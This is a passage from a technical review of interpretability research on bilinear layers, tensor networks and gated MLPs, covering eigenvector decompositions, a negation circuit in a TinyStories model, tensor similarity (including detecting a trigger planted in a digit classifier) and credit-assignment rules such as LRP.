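| Output features only | Eigendecomposition of $Q$ | A ranked list of input directions for each output feature |
| Neither | Higher-order SVD | A ranked list of output directions, each with its own interaction matrix |

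In a one-layer language model, tokens can serve as the known features. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) sorted the weights, without using an SAE, to find the token pairs that most strongly predict a quotation mark. One token in each pair arrives through an attention head, and the other is the current token. For one head, 99 of the top 100 pairs consisted of a speech verb, such as "shouted", and a comma or colon.

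Higher-order SVD is the fallback when no directions are known. Pearce and colleagues use a version that flattens the tensor's two input dimensions into one and applies ordinary SVD to the resulting matrix. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the most important output direction separated 1, 4 and 7, which have a prominent vertical line, from 5, which has a horizontal one. Less important directions were harder to describe, and overall the results were no easier to interpret than separate decompositions for each digit.

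### Strokes in handwritten digits

The digit classifier has one bilinear layer between an embedding of the pixels and a final linear layer. The final layer has an output direction for each digit, so the eigenvectors depend only on the weights. Many of them look like digits or parts of digits when plotted as images. For a 5, the first two positive eigenvectors match the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two match the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors mostly match evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right.

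Few of the 512 eigenvalues per digit are far from zero. In the earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues kept 10 of 300 eigenvectors per digit, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. The top eigenvectors are also similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 depending on model size.

These lists are short partly because of how the researchers trained the models. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, shrinks the long tail of small eigenvalues, and the digit models used ten times as much weight decay as the language models. Without added noise in the training images, the top eigenvectors also responded to stray pixels near the edge.

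Pearce and colleagues tested whether the eigenvectors affect classification by using them to construct masks, patterns added to an image to make the model misclassify it. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so adding one directly would also activate others. The researchers therefore used a pseudoinverse to make masks that each activate only one of the top eigenvectors. Making the masks required no training and no run of the model. Masks for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the model mistook more images for a 3. In a model trained without noise, a mask confined to rarely used pixels at the edge also caused misclassifications, which confirmed the overfitting seen in the eigenvectors.

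Another test used a task with a known answer, taken from a public interpretability challenge to work out how a network labels images. The rule was to answer "True" for any image that resembles a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and its eigenvector measures an image's similarity to that 1. The model squares this similarity, so the 1 and its negative count equally. Earlier solvers needed the dataset and a hint, but they worked on the original network, to which this method doesn't apply.

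### A circuit for "not"

In their language experiments, Pearce and colleagues first studied a six-layer, 33-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained SAEs with 2,048 features on the inputs and outputs of its MLP layers. In layer 4, they found two output features with almost opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.975). Both are active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". The feature they call *not-good* makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next, while *not-bad* does the same for words such as "bad" and "sad". In one story, the not-good feature is active when a lost train, stuck in a hole, is "not happy".

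The not-good feature has about 2.1 million possible pairs of input features. The pairs that interact most strongly combine a negation feature with a feature that predicts negative words. (The paper calls the latter features positive in one place, but the rest of its description fits features that predict negative words.) Both kinds of feature have negligible self-interactions, so the output feature needs both, like a logical AND. In a sad passage the model predicts a sad word, but after "not" it should predict a happy one. A feature for positive words interacts with negation with the opposite sign. These interactions with negation are all much larger than typical interactions, which have a standard deviation of 0.004.

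The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. This matches the worked example, where a product of two inputs gave one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. Merging the two eigenvectors as above gives two readings that are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about −0.03. When Pearce and colleagues plotted the input features along the two eigenvectors, the features formed clusters that lined up with two interpretable directions. One is the difference between "bad" and "good" in the model's output weights, and the other is the MLP's input for a text containing only "not". So this part of the layer roughly multiplies "this is a negation" by "a negative word is likely". That one product describes the many pairs formed by the several features on each side.

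The activation predicted from the two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation, or 0.76 on tokens where the feature is active. Squared, these correlations mean that a linear fit would explain about 44% and 58% of the variance. The rest comes from the other eigenvectors and from the SAE's own processing. Pearce and colleagues report no experiment in which they remove the two directions to see whether the model's next word changes. They say they cherry-picked the circuit, so it shows that a compact circuit can exist, but not that such circuits are common.

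### Two eigenvectors for most features

Pearce and colleagues ran a broader test on many output features in the TinyStories model and two models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. In each model, they took an MLP layer about two thirds of the way through and predicted its SAE features from a few eigenvectors. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector and rose steadily with more. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75.

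This is the best evidence for low rank in an MLP layer so far, since nobody picked the features by hand. But the researchers measured each correlation only on tokens where the feature was active, because the values on other tokens are mostly noise. The correlation would therefore not change even if two eigenvectors predicted a strong activation on thousands of tokens where the feature was inactive. Correlation also ignores overall scale, so the predictions could be consistently too large or too small. Averaging over features also hides failures on individual features. In a random sample of nine from the largest model, the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96.

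The result also depends on how well the researchers trained the SAE. In the largest model, they trained five SAEs on the same layer, each for twice as long as the last:

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mean correlation with two eigenvectors | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The mean correlation more than tripled with longer SAE training, although the SAEs reproduced the layer's output almost equally well. The layer's weights were the same each time, so whether a feature has low rank depends on the dictionary as well as the layer. An encouraging interpretation is that longer training finds directions that the layer really computes, and the correlation was still rising when the experiment ended. But someone with an under-trained SAE could have concluded from the same layer that interactions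 are not low-rank at all, and they could not have detected the problem from the usual reconstruction error.

The dependence on SAEs also weakens the claim that a model can be interpreted from its weights alone. In a deep language model, the output directions come from an SAE, which depends on the texts used to train it, as Pearce and colleagues acknowledge. A behaviour missing from those texts may have no output feature, and then nobody would think to decompose the matrix that produces it.

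### When perpendicular directions mislead

Eigenvectors of one matrix have to be perpendicular, but features in superposition overlap. Suppose an output is $(a\cdot x)^2 + (b\cdot x)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are unit vectors 60 degrees apart. The eigenvectors point along $a+b$ and $a-b$, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. The decomposition is exact, but neither eigenvector is $a$ or $b$.

In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues decomposed the direction for the word "swim" in a one-layer TinyStories model, after subtracting the average of several other verbs. Some eigenvectors had a clear theme, such as sentences with a water animal as the subject. But the top positive eigenvector was active both after phrases such as "love to" and in passages about putting on clothes, where "swim" is the start of "swimsuit". Because the formula squares each component, an eigenvector can also have two unrelated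 meanings, one for each sign.

The stable unit may therefore be the space that several directions span. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) supports this with a different method, which describes a language model's activations using quadratic functions of them. The individual components varied across repeated runs, but the subspace was stable. Structures with a rank above one were also common. These results concern activations, not MLP weights, but they suggest caution in interpreting each direction in a list on its own.

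*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that training keeps the directions separate. It considers an interaction matrix that gradient descent moves towards a fixed target matrix. If training starts from very small weights, the learned matrix lines up with the target's singular directions, and the strength of each direction then changes at its own rate, without cross terms. In principle, one could remove one direction without disturbing the rest, and the paper reports more selective removal than in ReLU networks on small algebraic tasks. The proof, however, assumes this alignment and shows only that it persists. Language models are also trained to predict the next token, not to match a target matrix, so the argument gives little reason to expect such clean separation in them.

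### What the missing curve costs

All of this is useful only if people are willing to train bilinear models. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared layer types with equal numbers of parameters in a Google text model. The bilinear version had a lower loss than ordinary ReLU layers (1.648 against 1.677) but a slightly higher loss than SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues ran a similar comparison on TinyStories, and so did Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*. The losses below are comparable only within a row.

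| Comparison | Bilinear | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|
| Shazeer's text model, equal parameters | 1.648 | 1.636 |
| Six-layer TinyStories model, equal data | 1.337 | 1.321 |
| Six-layer TinyStories model, equal training time | 1.337 | 1.336 |
| Four-layer TinyStories model, equal data | 1.907 | 1.904 |

In the six-layer model, SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data. But each bilinear training step is faster, so the difference almost vanished when both models trained for the same time. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Logan Riggs found the two layer types "basically the same" in models with about 500 million parameters. The variants in that experiment did much worse at the size of GPT-2 small, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for the standard design.

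Bilinear layers therefore seem to perform only slightly worse in language models, at least up to half a billion parameters. The gap was larger for images. On pictures of clothing, Abohwo and Mosen measured 84.6% accuracy for the bilinear layer and 86.8% for SwiGLU. They propose a new gate that closes most of this gap. The top eigenvectors of a layer with this gate closely match those of a bilinear layer, but the gate is nonlinear, so the sum of squared projections no longer describes the layer exactly.

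Habit is a bigger obstacle to using bilinear layers than any small drawback they have. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed models still use gated layers with a nonlinear activation function by default, and concludes that using a bilinear layer requires training a model from scratch.

### Converting an existing model

Fine-tuning might avoid that. The Swish curve has an adjustable form, $x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(\beta x)$. At $\beta = 1$ it is the usual SwiGLU gate, and at $\beta = 0$ it is $x/2$, a straight line, which makes the layer bilinear. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg set $\beta$ to zero in TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, and continued training on web text. In the earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues report these losses on held-out text:

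| Version of TinyLlama | Extra training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2.559 |
| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.354 |
| Gate unchanged | 105 million | 2.294 |

The bilinear versions beat the original only because they had adapted to the new text. The fair comparison is with the last row, which they did not match even with almost five times as much training. Lowering $\beta$ gradually instead of all at once made no difference to the final loss. In a later run with 400 million tokens for each version, Pearce and colleagues found a loss gap of about 0.05, or roughly 5% higher perplexity. That is a modest increase for a change to every MLP layer, and the extra training used only about 0.013% as many tokens as the original 3 trillion.

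The two models can have similar losses and still work differently. The researchers warn that fine-tuning may change the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably, and they recommend using the bilinear model rather than treating it as a guide to the original. A circuit found in the bilinear model is therefore only a hypothesis about the original.

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, leave the original model unchanged and approximate its MLP with a quadratic function. They assume Gaussian inputs, which lets them calculate the best-fitting coefficients directly. The resulting matrices have eigenvectors, as a bilinear layer's do, and the approximation error can be measured. For a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits, the quadratic function explained more than 95% of the variance in the output. But digit images are unusually easy to imitate with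 a mixture of Gaussians. Even for these images, the exact solution for a mixture required too much computation, so the researchers started from the solution for a single Gaussian and improved the fit by training. They did not test the method on a language model.

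## Stacked bilinear layers and whole networks written as tensors

The output of a single bilinear layer is a sum over pairs of inputs, and an eigendecomposition can often shorten that sum to a few terms. A second layer multiplies the outputs of the first. If the first computes $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$, the second can produce $x_1x_2x_3x_4$. Each layer doubles the degree, which is the number of factors in a term, so $L$ layers reach degree $2^L$. (Degree counts repeated inputs and order doesn't, so $x_1^2x_2^2$ has degree four but order two.) With $n$ inputs there are $\binom{n+k-1}{k}$ distinct products of degree $k$. For 100 inputs, this gives:

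| Bilinear layers | Degree | Distinct products of that degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5,050 |
| 2 | 4 | 4,421,275 |
| 3 | 8 | about 326 billion |
| 4 | 16 | about 15 quintillion |

Language models have far more than 100 dimensions, so listing the terms becomes hopeless after a layer or two.

### Redwood's attempt to write the terms out

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried a version of this in 2022. Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe the work, which Greenblatt never published, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. The aim was to explain how language models with two to four layers decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". Greenblatt rewrote each model as a sum of first-order terms, which track how individual words affect the prediction, and second-order and higher-order terms, then read a lot of web text to work out what the terms did. The method worked better on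 custom "polynomial" language models than on the usual architecture.

The choice between "is" and "was" was a deliberately hard question to study. It accounts for a relatively large part of a model's prediction error, and anything that helps with it is relevant. Researchers often study a behaviour because it looks easy to explain, as Pearce and colleagues did with their negation circuit.

Greenblatt found a large number of small heuristics. The model added up evidence from single words, subtracted a second-order correction, applied a third-order one, and used MLP layers for various other adjustments. Greenblatt saw no easy way to write this down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

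One reason the team stopped was that fifth-order terms required huge tensor calculations that were hard to make computationally practical, and it spent much of its effort on code for them. Greenblatt also came to doubt that splitting a model by order matches how the model works. Shlegeris doubts that networks contain groups of activations that interact only sparsely with other groups. By the end of 2022, both had become more pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability in general, partly because published explanations of other behaviours had scored badly on a test Redwood had developed.

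These are recollections of unpublished work on very small models, so they are weak evidence. Still, they point to two separate problems. There are too many possible terms to compute, and too many of them may matter. A better way of storing the terms can solve only the first problem.

### Keeping the polynomial factored

The product of four linear functions of 100 inputs, $(a\cdot x)(b\cdot x)(c\cdot x)(d\cdot x)$, can contain all 4,421,275 degree-four monomials when multiplied out. In factored form, it has only 400 weights and can be evaluated with four dot products and three multiplications.

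A tensor network does the same for a whole model. A tensor is an array with any number of indices. A tensor network is a graph that builds a large tensor from small ones. Each edge is an index that two small tensors share, and summing over that index merges them, an operation called contraction. Multiplying two matrices is a simple example. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* reports only a handful of recent works that analyse language models this way.

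Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, applied it to three stacked bilinear layers that classify photographs of house-number digits. Each layer uses its input twice, so the model unfolds into a tree with eight copies of the embedded image at the bottom. The embedding has 256 dimensions, so the full tensor for one digit would have $256^8$ entries, or about 18 quintillion. But all copies of a layer share the same weights, so if every layer is 256 wide, about 400,000 numbers are enough to store all three layers.

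Dooms and colleagues then simplified this tree without ever writing out the full tensor:

1. Starting from the input, they rewrote each layer so that its directions are perpendicular and have length one, and moved the leftover scaling into the next layer. The model still computes the same function.
2. At each connection between layers, they ranked the directions by their contribution to the whole tensor, including everything that later layers do with them.
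3. They removed the lowest-ranked directions.

Removing about 70% of the dimensions did not reduce accuracy, and removing about 90% reduced it slightly. Ranking the dimensions using the whole network made a big difference. The table compares this ranking with a separate SVD of each layer, using an effective number of dimensions that gives weak directions little weight.

| Connection | Each layer alone | Whole network |
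|---|---|---|
| Into layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Into layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Into layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Out of layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The numbers are low because the first two layers mostly add features together. The input includes a constant 1, and entries that pair a feature with it just pass the feature on. These entries make up about 90% of the norm of the interaction matrices in those layers. The model could use terms of degree eight, but most of the multiplying happens in the last layer. Tracing the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels through the early layers' linear terms gives images that look like digits.

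This is some evidence that networks use few of the interactions available to them. However, a small share of the norm can still have a large effect, and the paper doesn't test the model with the other 10% removed. Strong weight decay and noisy training images probably also helped keep the model simple. One of the paper's examples shows that a short list of top features can mislead. In a picture of a 3 that resembles a 9, the feature with the largest positive effect is one for 9. The model still narrowly classifies the image as a 3, because many small negative contributions count against 9.

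With one to four layers, the bilinear stacks scored 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below ReLU networks, although the paper's abstract describes their accuracy as equal to that of ordinary networks. Doubling a model's width also multiplies the computation needed for the simplification by 16. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to interpret because complicated interactions may span many layers. The tree would still store those interactions compactly, but people could not read them from it.

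### Attention without the softmax

To write a whole transformer this way, one also has to replace the softmax, which isn't a polynomial. The simplest substitute squares the attention scores. Bilinear attention is slightly more flexible and multiplies scores from two separate query–key matrices:

$$\text{weight} = (x_q^\top W_1\, x_k)\,(x_q^\top W_2\, x_k)$$

The head then multiplies this weight by a value vector, which brings the degree to five. Two such layers reach degree 25.

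Without the softmax, the attention one position receives no longer depends on the scores of other positions, a dependence that was a major omission from the lists of feature pairs for Haiku. But multiplying two scores together gives a higher-order expression. With 50 active features on each side, each score has 2,500 terms, and their product has 6.25 million, most of which involve four features. A person could read the two lists of 2,500 separately, but would still have to work out how they combine.

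Such models seem roughly competitive. In the 500-million-parameter experiment mentioned earlier, Logan Riggs also tried bilinear attention. The fully bilinear version needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss and had about 10% more parameters. This comparison does not account for speed. Softmax attention ran much faster because its code was optimised, although bilinear attention should in theory need less compute on very long texts. Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. The tested models also normalised their queries and keys, so a small part of each model was not a tensor network.

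### Comparing two networks over all inputs

Two networks can agree on every test image and still differ elsewhere. Comparing their weights directly doesn't settle the matter either, because reordering the hidden units changes the weight matrices but not the function. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose a measure for polynomial networks called tensor similarity. It works like a cosine similarity between functions, averaged over random inputs from a normal distribution:

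$$\text{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A(x)\cdot B(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,|A(x)|^2\;\mathbb{E}\,|B(x)|^2}}$$

Suppose $A = x_1x_2$ and $B = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$. If $x_3$ is zero in all the test data, $A$ and $B$ have identical outputs on that data. Over all inputs, the numerator is 1 and the two averages in the denominator are 1 and 2, so the similarity is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71.

For polynomials, one can calculate these averages from the weights, without sampling any inputs. In a deep network, the calculation goes layer by layer and keeps only a table $G$ that compares each output of a layer in one network with each output of the same layer in the other. For hidden units with readings $l, r$ in the first network and $l', r'$ in the second, the comparison is

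$$(l^\top G\, l')(r^\top G\, r') + (l^\top G\, r')(r^\top G\, l')$$

There are two terms because swapping a unit's readings doesn't change its output. The output weights combine these numbers into the table for the next layer. The computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the number of terms in the polynomial grows much faster.

Two single layers have a similarity of 1 if and only if their functions are the same up to a positive scale. Deeper networks can compute the same function and still score below 1, because the calculation allows for swaps only within each layer. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that allowing for all swaps would require the full tensor. For example, a network that computes $(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4)$ and one that computes $(x_1x_3)(x_2x_4)$ have identical functions, but every entry of $G$ after the first layer is zero, so their similarity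 is also zero. A high score is still good evidence that two deep networks compute the same function, but a low score may only mean that they compute it in a different order.

The main experiment inserted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The researchers trained a one-layer model on house-number digits, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labelling those images "9". The trigger then worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean test images was 81%. The table shows how clearly each measure separates checkpoints before the backdoor from those after it. Each score is the average similarity within each phase minus the average similarity between phases.

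| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity required a clean earlier checkpoint but no images. In another experiment, the researchers removed the digit 9 from the training data and continued training. The part of the tensor responsible for 9 became similar to what it had been before the model learned that digit. This did not happen when they continued training on all the digits.

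The largest test used a two-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters and bilinear attention. Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity showed several distinct phases, while other measures mostly separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The paper doesn't identify what changed between these phases. Some of the differences may not matter in practice, because tensor similarity assumes random normal inputs, which are very different from text. The method reduces a very large polynomial to a single number, or one number per output, which helps a researcher decide where to look but doesn't explain the mechanism.

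### Features that are quadratic

Polynomials can also describe the activations of an ordinary model. An SAE feature is active along one direction, whereas a feature in a bilinear autoencoder is a quadratic function of the activation vector, such as $(l\cdot x)(r\cdot x)$. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct all the pairwise products $x_ix_j$ instead of $x$. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, trained one on Qwen3-0.6B, whose activations have 1,024 dimensions and about a million such products. As with tensor similarity, they avoided writing the products out, because the reconstruction error depends only on dot products between the features' weights.

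They then combined features that work closely together and plotted the three most important dimensions of each combination. The first digits of years formed a circle, and different uses of "new" formed a triangle. About half of the roughly 50 candidates showed curved or clustered structure like this, and most of the others looked like plain directions. An SAE would need several features to cover such a circle, and nothing would indicate that they belong together.

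How simple these features look depends on the constraints used in training. For the newer Qwen 3.5, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* compares features that are single squared directions, sparse mixtures of them, and unrestricted quadratic functions. The unrestricted features gave the most accurate reconstruction and the single directions the least accurate. Five dimensions captured most of the sparse mixtures well, but the unrestricted features were consistently high-rank. So the low rank came from the researchers' constraints, which also made reconstruction less accurate. Individual features matched only 15–50% between autoencoders with different sparsity penalties, while the spaces they covered matched over 90% when the penalties were similar.

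Neither paper changes these features in the running model to see whether its behaviour changes. The plots show how the model arranges some of its information, but not what later layers do with it.

### One linear map per input

*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) leaves the transformer's architecture unchanged. It runs the model on one input and freezes everything that makes it nonlinear, including the attention weights and the scaling in each normalisation layer. It replaces each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input, so a neuron that turned 2 into 1.95 becomes a multiplication by 0.975. The whole model is then linear and can be written as a table that connects each dimension of each input token to each dimension of each output token. For BERT-Base, which has 768 dimensions, a text of 128 tokens gives about 9.7 billion entries.

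People can't read that table directly, so Atad and colleagues reduce it to one number per pair of tokens. In one version, the numbers for a predicted word add up to the model's score for that word, apart from bias terms. They show how much each input token contributed to the score, taking the MLP layers into account.

The map contains no products of features because they are absorbed into coefficients that change with every input. Like the frozen-attention approach, which it extends to the whole model, it can't explain why a head attended where it did. It is exact only at the chosen input. For example, the function $x^2$ has an output-to-input ratio of 3 at $x = 3$. Keeping that ratio fixed predicts 12 at $x = 4$, while the true value is 16 and the tangent line at $x = 3$ gives 15.

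To test the token scores, the researchers masked the highest-scoring tokens first and measured how much the model's final representation changed. Their scores identified influential tokens better than earlier ways of combining attention matrices did, both in BERT and in an image model. The results were less clear for language models that predict the next token, such as Pythia-1B, and memory requirements limited the experiments to models with at most a billion parameters.

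Some of these maps carry over to new inputs. In Pythia-1B, Atad and colleagues averaged the maps from three examples of a relation, such as which workplace goes with which job, and applied the average to new cases. For most relations, this reproduced the model's answer more often than an earlier linear method did. For some, such as the typical age for an occupation, both methods were close to random guessing. The researchers attribute this to the limits of describing a model with linear maps alone.

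## Gated MLPs in deployed language models

Bilinear layers and tensor networks are still research designs, and the gated MLPs in widely used models can't be written exactly as a sum over pairs of inputs. Researchers can still learn a good deal about what a single neuron does from its weights. Explaining what the model does on a whole prompt is harder, because every active neuron multiplies two signals. Most methods handle this by dividing credit for the product between the two signals.

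### What one neuron writes

With its output vector $w_{out}$ included, a SwiGLU neuron adds this to the residual stream:

$$\text{Swish}(w_{gate}\cdot x)\,(w_{in}\cdot x)\;w_{out}$$

The product in front of $w_{out}$ is the neuron's activation. Swish dips slightly below zero for mildly negative readings. For example, it turns −1 into −0.27. The earlier example had a gate that detects "a verb comes next" and an input reading for the next token *review*. Here we assume that $w_{out}$ also stands for *review*.

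| Gate reading | Input reading | Swish of gate | Activation | Effect on *review* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 | strengthens it |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 | weakens it |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 | weakens it slightly |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 | strengthens it slightly |
| −6 | 2 | −0.01 | −0.03 | almost none |

A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector, but this one can also subtract it. The neuron amplifies evidence for or against *review* when its gate is open, and reverses it when the gate is slightly negative. A GeGLU neuron behaves similarly.

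### Six classes of neuron

Gerstner and Schütze sort neurons by comparing what they read with what they write. They treat two vectors as related if their cosine similarity is above 0.5 or below −0.5, so one vector lies within 60 degrees of the other or of its opposite. This threshold is far above chance, since random vectors in OLMo-7B's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016. The sign of the similarity matters only between $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$, because flipping both vectors leaves the neuron unchanged. The last column comes from their counts for OLMo-7B, which has 352,256 MLP neurons.

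| Class | $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ | $w_{gate}$ and $w_{out}$ | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | similar | related | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | similar | unrelated | 34.7% |
| Depletion | opposite | related | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | opposite | unrelated | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | unrelated | related | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | 54.6% |

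The *review* neuron above is a conditional enrichment neuron, because it strengthens what it reads only when the model predicts a verb. A depletion neuron removes a direction it detects. A proportional-change neuron writes along its gate direction by an amount that depends on its reading along a different direction.

In all 12 models studied from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, the median similarity between $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ is positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end. So early neurons tend to add to what they read, and the last ones tend to subtract from it. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons write along a direction they read, and the share rises to 50% in layers 7–11. More than 80% of these neurons do conditional enrichment.

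Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early neurons add related facts to a concept, such as "Dublin" to "Ireland", and that the late ones remove information that the next token doesn't need. They haven't yet tested this by removing the neurons. Their main case studies come from the last few layers of OLMo-7B, where neurons are easier to interpret, so we learn little from them about the early layers, where enrichment is most common.

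One of these case studies shows why a neuron's class alone doesn't determine what it does. A depletion neuron in the last layer has a $w_{in}$ that points towards *again*, while its other two vectors point away from it. After the word "once", the model already weakly predicts *again*. The gate reading is then slightly negative and the input reading positive, so the activation is negative. Subtracting a vector that points away from *again* makes *again* more likely. A depletion neuron can therefore strengthen a prediction through the small negative values of Swish, which people often ignore.

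In most neurons, $w_{gate}$ and $w_{in}$ are almost perpendicular, so the neuron multiplies two different readings. Both readings can still be evidence for the same concept. For example, one neuron promotes *well* after "Oh" when both readings indicate that *well* is likely. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. It is possible because two perpendicular vectors, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), can both be fairly similar to a third, (1, 1). A neuron that needs both readings to be positive responds strongly in only a quarter of the plane, whereas a single reading would be positive in half of it, so double checking reduces false alarms. It also makes feature interactions harder to count, because some of these products combine two pieces of evidence for one feature.

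### Dividing a product between its factors

Researchers often trace a prediction to earlier parts of a model by passing credit backward from the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of rules for doing this. The rules distribute each unit's credit among its inputs and are designed to keep the total constant from layer to layer. At a gated neuron, the rule has to divide the credit between the gate reading and the input reading. The table shows four ways to assign the credit when the gate reading is 3 and the input reading is 2, which gives an activation of 5.72.

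| Rule | Credit to gate reading | Credit to input reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each reading in turn | 5.72 | 5.72 | 11.43 |
| Multiply each reading by its gradient | 6.53 | 5.72 | 12.24 |
| Freeze the gate | 0 | 5.72 | 5.72 |
| Half rule | 2.86 | 2.86 | 5.72 |

The first two rules count the product about twice. Freezing the gate treats the 2.86 as a constant, as frozen attention does with attention weights. The layer is then linear for this input and the total is correct, but freezing attributes none of it to whatever opened the gate.

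The half rule first replaces Swish with multiplication by a constant (here 0.953), as *TensorLens* does, and then halves the gradient of each factor. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version, in which each factor in a product of $N$ factors gets $1/N$ of the credit. This agrees with the Shapley value, a standard way to share credit, if absent factors are set to zero.

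The result of an equal split depends on how one writes the calculation. If all three factors are multiplied in one step, each gets a third. If the model first multiplies $x$ and $y$ and then multiplies the result by $z$, halving at each step gives $z$ a half and the other two a quarter each, even though the function is the same.

The result also depends on what the input is compared with. Suppose two prompts have the same gate reading of 3, but input readings of 2 and −2. The activation differs by 11.43, all of it due to the input reading. Freezing the gate credits the input reading with the full 11.43, while the half rule credits it with 5.72. If the input reading instead stays at 2 and the gate reading falls from 3 to 0, the activation falls by 5.72. The half rule then credits the gate with 2.86 and freezing credits it with nothing, so neither rule is better in general.

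Like Integrated Gradients, both rules do not show that the readings only work together. If the readings had two separate effects of 2.86, removing one would leave the other's effect intact, but here removing either one removes the whole effect. Someone who wants to switch off a behaviour needs to know which case applies.

The sign of the credit can also mislead. With readings of 3 and −2, the activation is −5.72 and the half rule gives the gate −2.86, as if the expectation of a verb were evidence against *review*. With readings of 3 and 2, the same gate reading gets +2.86. The gate's average credit over these two inputs is zero, although closing it would have changed the activation by 5.72 each time.

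### Testing the rules

A rule can hide an interaction and still help find the parts of a model that matter. Most tests measure only how well the rule finds those parts.

Achtibat and colleagues tested how well different methods assign credit to input tokens. They replaced the tokens with a neutral value, starting with either the most or the least important, and measured the gap in the model's confidence between the two orders. A bigger gap means the method ranked the tokens better. On Wikipedia text with Llama 2-7B, their rules scored 10.9. An older LRP variant, which passes no credit through the softmax and so in effect freezes attention, scored 7.9, and Integrated Gradients scored 4.1.

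In a question-answering test with Mixtral 8x7B, the token with the most credit was part of the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for the older variant. In Flan-T5-XL, the figures were much closer, at 94% and 91%. Passing credit to the attention weights therefore seems to help, in some models a lot. But these are tests of attention and of whole models, so they don't show whether splitting the credit inside a gated MLP is better than freezing the gate.

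In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) applied such rules to components inside the model. The most direct way to measure a component's effect is activation patching, which replaces its activation with the one from another prompt and reruns the model. This is slow, so people often estimate the effect from the gradient instead. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with LRP coefficients. The researchers compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. The table gives the correlations for the MLP outputs of the models with gated MLPs.

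| Model | Gradient estimate | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 |

The paper's headline result is a much larger increase, from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 Large. But GPT-2 has no gates, so the half rule did not contribute to this increase. It came from the rules for normalisation layers and activation functions, which also apply to the models in the table. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't report results with and without the half rule, so it is unclear how much the rule contributes in gated models. The method did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model they tested.

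### Circuits made of neurons

Many researchers use SAEs or transcoders because they believe that single neurons are too hard to interpret and that too many neurons take part in each behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the research lab Transluce, challenge the second belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

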